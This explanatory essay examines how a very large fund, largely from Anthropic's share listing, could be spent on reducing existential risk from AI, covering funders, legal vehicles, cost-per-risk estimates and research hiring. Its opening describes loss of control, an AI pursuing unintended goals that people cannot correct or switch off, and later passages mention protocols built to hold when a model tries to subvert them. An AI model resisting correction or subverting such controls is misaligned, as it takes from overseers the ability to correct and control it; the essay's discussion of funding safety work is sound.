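# How to spend a very large fund on reducing existential risk from AI

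## Who holds the money and what is already funded

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Biased hiring software and mass unemployment don't count, however much harm they do, because societies can recover from them. Writers on the subject usually have one of three routes in mind. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The second is misuse, which is deliberate harm on a vast scale, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to help design a pathogen. The third is a seizure of power, in which a small group, perhaps inside a government or an AI company, uses AI to take control and nobody can dislodge it afterwards.

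AI companies acknowledge some of this danger in their own legal documents. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had to list its risks in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It warned that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warned of new bioweapons, a destabilised geopolitical order and AI beyond human understanding and control, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors and organisations, reports that critics call such outcomes speculative, and adds that donors get little feedback about which efforts work because the harms lie in the future.

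Private donors have paid for work on reducing existential risk from AI for about two decades. Campos and Schiff trace this funding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI and which turned to the dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced the institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. The overlap between safety funding and AI development is now far larger, because the biggest new charitable pledges consist of shares in the companies that build the most capable models.

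### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, "Voluntary, revocable," *Fortune*, 2026). The charitable money linked to the listing comes from the founders, a company-owned fund, and employees, whose gifts the company matches.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. At $83 a share, 80% of that holding is worth $112 billion, the figure in an Associated Press report on KSL. Sataua's figure of nearly $80 billion uses the last private price, a little under $59. The pledge is not legally binding. The prospectus, which Canelakes quotes, describes the promises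 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

The founders also cannot sell much yet. A lock-up, the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell, binds them for up to 365 days from November 18. Some shares become eligible for release after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027, and the lock-up can end early once Anthropic has reported its third-quarter 2027 results.

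The money in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is more certain, because the company has already put in 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total. They were worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* report that the baseline is the listing price. If so, the board could make the next addition when the share price reaches about $124.50. That addition would be worth about $42 billion, based on the pre-listing share count.

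Anthropic still solely owns the Public Benefit Fund, however, and has announced no timetable for paying anything out. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to "specific populations" and help for workers whom AI displaces. It explains that safety research stays inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This gives little reason to expect the fund to become a $74 billion endowment for outside safety research.

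About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares directs 4,000 to charity, worth about $350,000 at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. *TechCrunch* estimated employee pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when the stock was at about $95. At $87.64, they would be worth about $21 billion and $49 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. No law sets a deadline for those grants.

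The founders, the Public Benefit Fund, the employees and the match together account for about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the company before the listing. Reuters gave a similar figure, "roughly 20%", in an October report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the promised donations by about $3 billion. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed the next day at $88.91, so headlines a few days apart can differ by tens of billions of dollars even if no pledge has changed.

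### The OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A restructuring in October 2025 left it with roughly 26% of the company. AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, which would make the foundation's stake worth about $220 billion. On paper, that is almost as much as all the Anthropic channels combined.

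The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little compared with its assets. The best available tally is weak. It comes from 理财随手记 (2026), *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*, a post on the Chinese site Sina Finance that is labelled as AI-generated. According to the post, the Foundation granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, with nearly all of the 2025 money going as unrestricted gifts to 208 American nonprofits. The 2025 grants were about 0.025% of the $167 billion in assets that the post says the Foundation held at the end of that year. The post also reports $1 billion in grants approved over eight months, apparently in 2026, with several hundred million dollars already paid. These figures need to be confirmed against the Foundation's accounts before anyone relies on them.

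When OpenAI restructured, the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment, divided between health and technical work on what it calls AI resilience. Its website now also lists a programme for civil society. It describes resilience work as practical technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which could cover both power grid software and the control of a superhuman system. Its announcements in September 2026 included health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology. That month Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the board. His arrival may shift the balance toward such work, but the published programmes do not yet show this.

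Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has the longest record of the large funders. It advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, who give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to the Associated Press report, it has directed more than $8 billion in grants since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so part of the gain from Anthropic's listing may go to the same causes.

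Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also backed Anthropic early, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers each judge how much good each additional dollar would do at every applicant organisation, and a formula turns their judgements into proposed grants. Its rounds total tens of millions of dollars a year. That is small compared with the other sums here, but most of it goes to AI risk, which is not true of any other large pool in the table below.

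The table values Anthropic shares at $87.64, the closing price on November 23, 2026.

| Source of money | Pledged, still changeable | Legally committed | Sellable now | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | About $118bn ($112bn at the listing price) | Nothing under the pledge itself | Lock-up until May to November 2027 | Recipients undecided |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | A further 2% of the company per 50% rise in value, if the board agrees | About $74bn in shares, in a company-owned LLC | No timetable announced | No grants announced |
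| Anthropic employees | About $21bn | Only shares already given to a charity or donor-advised fund | Mostly locked until spring 2027 | No total published |
| Anthropic's match | About $49bn | Depends on employees' gifts | Mostly locked until spring 2027 | No total published |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn of programme spending | About $220bn in shares, owned by a nonprofit | Mostly unlisted shares at the end of 2025 | About $41m in 2025; $1bn reportedly approved since |
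| Coefficient Giving | $1bn to the charity evaluator GiveWell | – | – | Over $8bn since 2014, all causes |

The history of past fortunes gives some reason to discount the left-hand column. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom the Associated Press interviewed, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to move with more urgency. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, points to the difficulty of placing the money well when experienced grantmakers are scarce.

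### How much reaches AI safety

Most of this money is not earmarked for existential risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in an essay in which he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Sataua). At least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children. Charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff.

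Anthropic's corporate giving also goes mainly to causes other than existential risk. Canelakes lists $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to recipients including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The item closest to existential risk is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, and Canelakes classes it as policy spending.

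But even a small share of the total would greatly increase philanthropic funding for AI safety. The most recent estimate of that funding is in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million a year for AI safety. The range depends on the accuracy of the climate figure and the rounded ratio, and it excludes spending by governments and AI companies. One per cent of the Anthropic pledges and shares, about $2.6 billion, would cover three to six years at that rate.

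Coefficient Giving published the estimate without splitting it by type of work. Its own grants fall under three headings. Visibility grants pay for tests and data that show what AI systems can do, such as Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that developers run on new models before release. Safeguards grants include funding for Redwood Research's work on protocols that should hold even when a model tries to subvert them, and for policy research on controlling AI chips. Capacity grants pay for training, such as the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

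One donor family dominates this funding. Coefficient Giving calls its own share concentrated, and many grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source. Coefficient therefore claims that it can usually point other funders to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. That multiple deserves caution because Coefficient made the comparison itself while recruiting donors. The reasoning is still plausible, since a conservative policy group in Washington, for example, gains more from a donor its audience trusts than from another cheque from the same foundation.

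Industry spends far more on AI than philanthropists spend on AI safety. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan several hundred billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI data centres. According to Mint, Anthropic alone spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. That is nearly 12 times the upper estimate for a full year of AI safety philanthropy. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's future computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A philanthropic pool of $10 billion, "the fund" in the worked examples that follow, would equal 13 to 22 years of safety philanthropy at the 2024 rate and a little over 1% of those commitments.

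### The legal containers

How an organization can use its money also depends on its legal form. In the United States, donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose any candidate and may do only limited lobbying. Most public charities can choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of their first $500,000 of spending and a declining percentage of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap with a budget of $17 million, so one that spends $1 billion on AI safety can spend no more on lobbying than one that spends $17 million. Charities outside the formula must keep their lobbying "insubstantial", for which the law sets no numerical limit. Non-partisan policy research does not count as lobbying, so think tanks can operate as charities.

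A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It must distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. Tax penalties effectively prevent it from lobbying directly, but it may give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its own limits. The foundation and its insiders together usually may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

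A donor who gives to a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction immediately and permanently gives up ownership of the money. The charity that runs the account makes the final decision on every grant. The money may not go to candidates, super PACs or individuals. Grants to organizations that aren't charities must have a charitable purpose and extra supervision, which many charities that run these accounts decline to provide.

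A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, as long as that is not its main activity. It generally does not have to disclose its donors, and they get no income tax deduction. A super PAC, which exists to influence elections, may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Donors who give a super PAC shares that have risen in value also owe tax on the gain, which they would avoid by giving the shares to a charity.

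Anthropic chose to make its Public Benefit Fund an LLC, which is an ordinary company with no required payout. An LLC can give to charities, pay individuals or invest, and it can legally fund politics. Anthropic has ruled out using the equity the fund holds for lobbying or political giving.

These rules matter most when shares change hands, because money can move from a less restricted vehicle into a charity but hardly ever back. An employee who puts stock into a donor-advised fund can no longer use it to pay for an election campaign. The founders have made no such transfer under their pledge, so their undistributed shares are the largest part of the new Anthropic money that could still pay for unlimited lobbying or for elections.

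## How to compare uses of the money

American regulators value the prevention of one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used that figure to work out what the United States should spend. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than the annual American GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger arrives within the next two decades, Jones thinks investing 5% of GDP a year could make sense, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

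The $100,000 counts only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say governments should argue for prevention on this basis, because appeals to the vast number of future people would also demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government cannot impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

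Governments may still underspend. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. That might explain why the field is short of money, but it isn't evidence that more money would reduce the risk.

### How Jones gets from the value of life to a budget

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how far each dollar lowers the risk, and Jones had no data on that, so he assumed a figure. In a full draft from March 2025, Jones sets the risk without any spending at 1% and supposes that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part. After a country has spent g years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

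0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^g

Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. People in the model keep spending until giving up another dollar of consumption would hurt them as much as the extra safety would help. With these inputs, Jones finds that the optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

The optimal amount depends heavily on how effective the spending is assumed to be. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimal amount drops to 7.2% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2% and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99%. The optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low, the spending did little,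 or both. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

However, spending at the 15.8% rate would cost about four times what the added safety is worth. Ten years at that rate would cost each American about $134,000. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error appears to come from mismatched units. Jones measures spending over a ten-year period but leaves the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times too valuable relative to its cost. With the units matched, the first dollar of spending in his baseline buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 8% average comes from the same equations and is probably too high as well.

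Large sums can still be justified. Jones's 1% is a cautious starting point, since the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At 5%, the first dollar buys about $2 of safety, and heavy spending makes sense again. The $100,000 calculation also still holds because it doesn't depend on how effective the spending is, though every estimate of how much to spend does. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify, but his closing list of open questions included which mitigation strategies are effective.

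A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. Another commenter suggested that the money would save far more lives in global health. Jones's baseline allows a rough test of this. The fund's $10 billion is about 0.03% of American GDP, and at his assumed effectiveness it would lower the risk by about one chance in a million. Across eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving roughly 9,000 lives, at $1.1 million each. American regulators would consider this good value, but the best global health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, save a life for around $5,000. On these numbers, a donor who cares only about people alive today should give to those charities instead.

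But Jones chose his effectiveness figure to describe a programme costing trillions of dollars. The first few billion, spent on the best people and projects, could easily be thousands of times more effective per dollar than the average spending in a programme of that size. The relevant figure for the fund is the effectiveness of those early dollars.

### What to measure

Uses of the money can be compared by how much they change the probability of catastrophe. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. Averting one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 people now alive, on average. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post that measures risk reduction in millionths, liked such units because people can use them to compare projects even if they disagree greatly about how many humans will ever live. Another commenter pointed out that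 two people who agree that a project halves the risk for the next five years can still disagree about its total effect, because one of them expects the dangerous period to last fifty years.

Risk reduction per dollar has to mean the reduction from the next dollar. In a field that already has money, the average reduction per dollar overstates this. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* raised the same problem with dividing the field's whole chance of success by its headcount. The commenter argued that 500 researchers would have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would, which means the next researcher adds less than the average one.

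The fund should also count only its counterfactual effect, which is what happens with its money compared with what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for a project anyway, the fund's effect is whatever that donor does with the money they save. AI companies also do some safety work without outside funding, for commercial reasons. *When is AI safety research harmful?* distinguishes highly theoretical safety research, which might never happen without outside support, from experimental work, which has a smaller counterfactual effect. A donor could therefore prefer a weaker project that nobody else will fund.

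Absorptive capacity is how much money a use can take each year before more money does little good. A small donor can ignore it, but for a $10 billion fund it may matter more than anything else on the list, because even an excellent organisation with 30 staff cannot spend $1 billion a year well.

Speed matters because protection that arrives after the catastrophe is worthless. A project that takes six years to deliver should get no credit for futures in which the danger peaks in three. If a donor thinks those futures are 40% likely, the project keeps at most 60% of the value it would have if it were certain to arrive in time.

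Some projects can also raise the risk. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how safety research can do this. It makes AI systems better at doing what people want, so companies deploy them more readily, and if the underlying problem is very hard, some systems that look safe won't be. In a different kind of example from the field's early history, an introduction by Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor. An estimate of a project's benefits has to subtract the chance of harm multiplied by its size.

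The easier a project is to stop, the more harm the fund can avoid if it backfires. Suppose a $1 billion project has an even chance of lowering the risk by 0.4 percentage points or raising it by 0.2. Its expected benefit is 0.1 points. If the fund can find out early that the project is raising the risk, and stop it before any damage, the expected benefit doubles to 0.2. A contract that the fund can cancel after a year is therefore worth more than an equally promising gift it can't take back.

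### Dividing a budget between two uses

Suppose that spending x_i on use i lowers existential risk by

a_i ln(1 + x_i/s_i)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant s_i represents absorptive capacity: once spending reaches s_i, the next dollar does half as much as the first. The constant a_i sets the size of the effect. When spending is far above s_i, each doubling lowers the risk by about 0.69 × a_i.

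The next dollar given to use i lowers the risk in proportion to a_i/(s_i + x_i). Moving a dollar from a use with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio therefore lowers the total risk. A fixed budget reduces risk the most when the ratio is equal across all the uses that get money. A use gets nothing if its ratio at the first dollar, a_i/s_i, is below that common level.

The inputs in this example are invented. Use A has a = 0.2 percentage points and s = $0.1 billion, like a small field with excellent projects that soon run out. Use B has a = 0.3 percentage points and s = $1 billion. Its first dollar does only 15% as much as A's, but its returns fall much more slowly.

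| Budget | To A | To B | Total fall in risk | Cost of the next basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | $0.1bn | nothing | 0.14 points | $10m |
| $1bn | $0.74bn | $0.26bn | 0.49 points | $42m |
| $10bn | $4.34bn | $5.66bn | 1.33 points | $222m |

A donor with less than about $570 million does best by giving everything to A. Above $3.4 billion, B gets the larger share, and as the budget grows the split approaches 40% to A and 60% to B, the ratio of their values of a. Advice to give to A because it is far better, which suits a small donor, would therefore misdirect most of a large donor's money.

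Splitting the money between A and B can reduce risk more than funding A alone, even when B is the weaker option. Putting the whole $10 billion into A would lower the risk by 0.92 points and putting it all into B would lower it by 0.72, but splitting it would lower it by 1.33. A donor working from a ranked list of causes may miss that gain by funding only the top entry.

The best split also depends on what other donors spend. If new donors, perhaps Anthropic's staff, put $2 billion into A, the fund should cut its own spending there from $4.34 billion to $3.14 billion and move the difference to B. Total spending on A would still rise, from $4.34 billion to $5.14 billion.

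The formula adds the effects of the two uses, but in real projects those effects may depend on each other. A method for controlling powerful AI systems does little if no company adopts it, and a law requiring companies to use such a method does little if none exists, so funding either one raises the value of funding the other. The formula also treats the budget as a single sum and leaves out how the value of money changes over time. Still, to use it, a donor has to state how much good the first dollars would do in each use and how quickly the returns would fall as spending grows. Most arguments about where to give cover only the first dollars.

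### What a basis point might cost

Nobody can measure these constants directly, because a trial would need many copies of the world, some with the funding and some without. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), Nuño Sempere goes through ten ways of estimating them and prefers two: counting intermediate results, and checking each project against rough upper and lower limits on what a basis point should cost.

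Sempere's ambitious limit is the price at which the existing community of donors could eliminate the risk by spending all its money, about $5.4 million per basis point. A project that costs less than this deserves enthusiastic funding. His permissive limit is about $3 billion per basis point, based on an imagined effort that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes a 100% risk. He would reject anything more expensive. Sempere did most of this work years before he published it, and the ambitious limit rises when donors have more money, so Anthropic's listing should have raised it considerably.

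Sempere's estimate of the cost of reducing existential risk through technical AI safety research falls between the two limits. He bases it on guesses about the research community's size and total value. His range runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk, with a median of $27 million. The bottom of the range can't apply to the whole fund, because $10 billion would then lower existential risk by more than 55 percentage points, which is more than most people's estimates of the total risk.

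*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the risk averted per person rather than per dollar. Its main model is logarithmic, like the allocation rule. It assumes that 350 people work in the field now and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, so one more career lowers it by 49 in a million. A linear model, in which 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points, gives 10 in a million. A third model, in which a tenth of the people do 90% of the good, gives an average of 286 in a million for people already in the field, which is probably too high for the next recruit. The table converts these figures into dollars by assuming that a career costs $10 million in pay, overheads and computing, an amount invented for this conversion.

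| Basis of the estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research, from the value of the whole field | $1.8m to $1.25bn |
| One more researcher, three models | $3.5m to $100m |
| Ambitious limit | $5.4m |
| Permissive limit | About $3bn |
| Level with global health, counting only people alive today | About $4bn |
| Effectiveness assumed in Jones's baseline | About $890bn |

Even one author's estimates can differ by a factor of about 6,000. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives 830 years of life saved per researcher in its low case and 5 million in its median case. Most of the gap comes from guesses about how likely research is to reduce the risk and by how much. The low case assumes a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and the median case assumes a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, which makes the expected reduction 250 times as large. *What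 is the expected value of working on AI safety?* values an early-career researcher at a few million dollars a year, using assumptions its author considers very conservative. The author endorses this figure only as a demonstration of what those sceptical assumptions imply.

One objection is that all of these estimates are guesses, and that stating them in dollars per basis point makes them look like knowledge. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, made the sharper argument that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally even when they are unbiased. A very high estimate based on weak evidence is more likely to be wrong than right, so a donor who always picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick the most overestimated ones. A commenter on the microdooms post later raised the same argument.

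A donor can correct for errors in estimates of a project's value. Suppose that projects typically differ in true value by a factor of 10, while estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100. Under the standard statistical adjustment, a project that looks 1,000 times better than average is probably about 4 times better. It still ranks first for funding, but this smaller advantage no longer justifies abandoning all other projects.

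Donors who refuse to estimate how much good each use of the money would do still make that comparison implicitly. A donor who gives $3 billion to research and $1 billion to lobbying, and is satisfied with that split, has judged that the next dollar would do about as much good in one as in the other. Sempere notes that grant evaluators mostly use expert intuition, which has an implicit standard of the same kind. Writing the estimates down at least lets other people dispute them.

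Dividing the fund also requires less knowledge than the complaint suggests. Doubling both values of a in the example leaves the split unchanged, so two people who disagree about whether AI poses a 2% or a 20% risk can still agree on how to divide the fund if they agree on how the uses compare. Moderate errors in the comparison reduce the benefit only slightly. If the fund's managers think A is half as effective as it really is, they give it $2.7 billion instead of $4.34 billion and lose 2% of the possible reduction in risk. If they think A is ten times as effective as it really is, they give it $9.55 billion and lose 23%.

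Getting the sign wrong does far more harm. If A raises existential risk by as much as the fund expected A to lower it, the $4.34 billion spent on A adds more risk than the $5.66 billion spent on B removes, and the fund raises existential risk by 0.19 percentage points overall.

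## Paying for safety research and the people who do it

A grant for safety research lowers existential risk only if a research group hires people, they find something useful, and an AI company puts the finding into practice. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a $10 million grant has an 80% chance of assembling its team, the team has a 25% chance of a useful result, and a company has a 20% chance of adopting it. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of success, so each adopted result costs an average of $250 million in grants. Doubling the chance of adoption would halve that cost, while perfect hiring would cut it by only a fifth.

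### Where research grants fail

A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving regularly saw the organisation reject promising applications, or leave them waiting, because it had too few staff to assess them. The organisation has since sped up. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a first grant of $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

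Other groups have the money but can't find the people. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what frontier models can do without human help, has 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times larger and says METR can raise the money but lacks candidates (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026, relaying a Business Insider interview). Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found the same shortage among the outside auditors that a proposed Massachusetts law would send into AI companies.

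The field has plenty of beginners. According to an April 2026 review of its hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year, and many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But experienced researchers who can supervise beginners are scarce. Senior operations managers are scarce too, and a group without one may be unable to take on another five researchers.

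The results of safety research are harder to judge than the number of people hired to do it. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists more than 150 papers from 446 fellows of the MATS programme, with over 7,400 citations. A funder can tell from these figures that other people read the fellows' research, but not whether it has made any AI system safer.

Tests have been the most successfully adopted kind of safety research. Before releasing new models, developers check them for biological risks with LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that Coefficient Giving helped pay for. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up Redwood Research's work on protocols for controlling untrustworthy models. METR helped propose frontier safety policies, in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and most major developers now have one. All of these cost a company little compared with delaying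 a product. Funding research isn't enough to make a company accept a safeguard that holds up a release or makes its model worse to use.

### What researchers and research groups cost

Pay for similar work varies enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark figures from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a star at a frontier lab. METR advertises base pay of $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, somewhat below the top figure in the Business Insider interview, and may pay exceptional researchers much more.

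| What the money buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Independent researcher on a typical stipend | About $100,000 a year |
| Researcher at METR | $250,000 to $450,000 a year in base pay |
| Senior researcher at a frontier lab | About $500,000 to $1 million a year |
| Star researcher at a frontier lab | Over $30 million a year |
| One more place on a MATS fellowship | $40,800 |
| Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI | $68 million over three years |
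| Its support for Kairos, which backs university groups and new organisations | $50 million over two years |
| Its support for Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years |

A METR researcher costs $500,000 to $900,000 a year if benefits, managers and computing together cost as much as base pay. At that price, $1 billion a year would employ between 1,100 and 2,000 people. One rough extrapolation puts the whole field at about 1,400 full-time workers, though a Coefficient Giving grantmaker considers that too low. So $1 billion a year could roughly double the field at ordinary non-profit pay, if enough suitable people existed.

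Fellowships look cheap by comparison. If 80% of MATS alumni go on to work in the field, as the programme reports, each one who does so costs $51,000 at the price in the table. If half of those would have entered the field anyway, each additional researcher costs $102,000. These figures leave out mentors' time, which is the scarce input. The price is also rising. The summer 2026 programme offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, while a technical fellow in winter 2027 can get about $62,000 in stipend and computing over twelve weeks, not counting housing and meals.

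Budgets are growing quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Its own estimate implies that the whole field received less than that from philanthropy in 2024. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on mathematically rigorous methods. FAR.AI, a research group that also runs workshops, raised over $30 million from several donors, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and plans to train at least 20 fellows a year.

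### Hiring researchers from the labs at lab pay

A post on an AI safety forum estimates the most a donor could spend on talent. In its scenario, the donor hires 50 exceptional researchers at $100 million a year each, the sum Meta reportedly offered in 2025, and 200 more junior people at $10 million each. The first group would cost $5 billion a year and the second $2 billion, for a total of $7 billion. At that rate, the fund would run out of money in 17 months.

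Hiring through a charity would cost more, because American tax-exempt organisations owe a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million. The tax would add about $1.4 billion a year, bringing the total to $8.4 billion, excluding computers. A for-profit company could avoid the tax, but donors could not deduct what they put into it.

Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of the idea. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief told staff that only a few leadership roles came with offers of that size. By the end of June Mark Zuckerberg had announced 11 recruits to a new superintelligence laboratory, seven of them from OpenAI. At least two other recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

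Very large offers do persuade some excellent people to move, but dozens rather than hundreds. The forum estimate assumes 250, which its author calls the most optimistic case. A safety organisation would offer a better cause than Meta did, but the best lab researchers are already rich, many are loyal to their colleagues, and some prefer building more capable systems to studying how systems fail. Someone who excels at building them may also be mediocre at safety research.

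Epoch AI's account of star pay gives another reason for doubt. A lab can run only a limited number of large experiments, so if a star learns something from three in ten and a very good researcher from two, hiring more very good researchers won't close the gap. The star's small advantage applies across nearly a billion users, so the lab can afford to pay many times more for someone who is only 50% better. A donor who matches the offer pays for commercial value that the donor doesn't receive.

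Safety work can spread in the same way, since one good method could protect every model a company releases. But the donor would still need to believe that the more expensive option had an enormous advantage, because $100 million would cover at least 110 METR researchers for a year. METR can't currently find 110 more people, so this comparison makes the cheaper option look better than it is, but the fund could also spend the money on something other than research.

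A smaller version makes more sense. The fund could offer 100 experienced lab researchers $2 million a year each, for a total of about $220 million including the tax. It should choose people who can supervise others. The salary is at least twice what most senior lab researchers earn, though far less than the stars earn. If only 20 people join in the first year, the fund will have spent $44 million and can drop the plan. The fund should also track where each recruit came from, because hiring someone from a lab's own safety team weakens that team, and the gain is only the difference in value between the person's old and new work.

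### Should the whole field pay more?

Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. Non-profits lose people to companies that pay twice as much, and low pay deters good researchers who have families, debts or no strong prior interest in existential risk. Raising pay by $200,000 for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $200 million a year, or 2% of the fund.

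The cost per additional researcher could still be high, because most of a general pay rise goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose those 1,000 researchers earn $300,000 and the rise takes them to $500,000. If it attracts 100 more people at the new rate, the extra spending is $250 million, or $2.5 million per newcomer. If it attracts 500, the cost falls to $900,000 each. METR advertises pay "competitive with top AI labs" and still can't fill its posts, which suggests that the smaller response is more likely in the short run. The response could be larger over five years, since students choose careers partly by pay.

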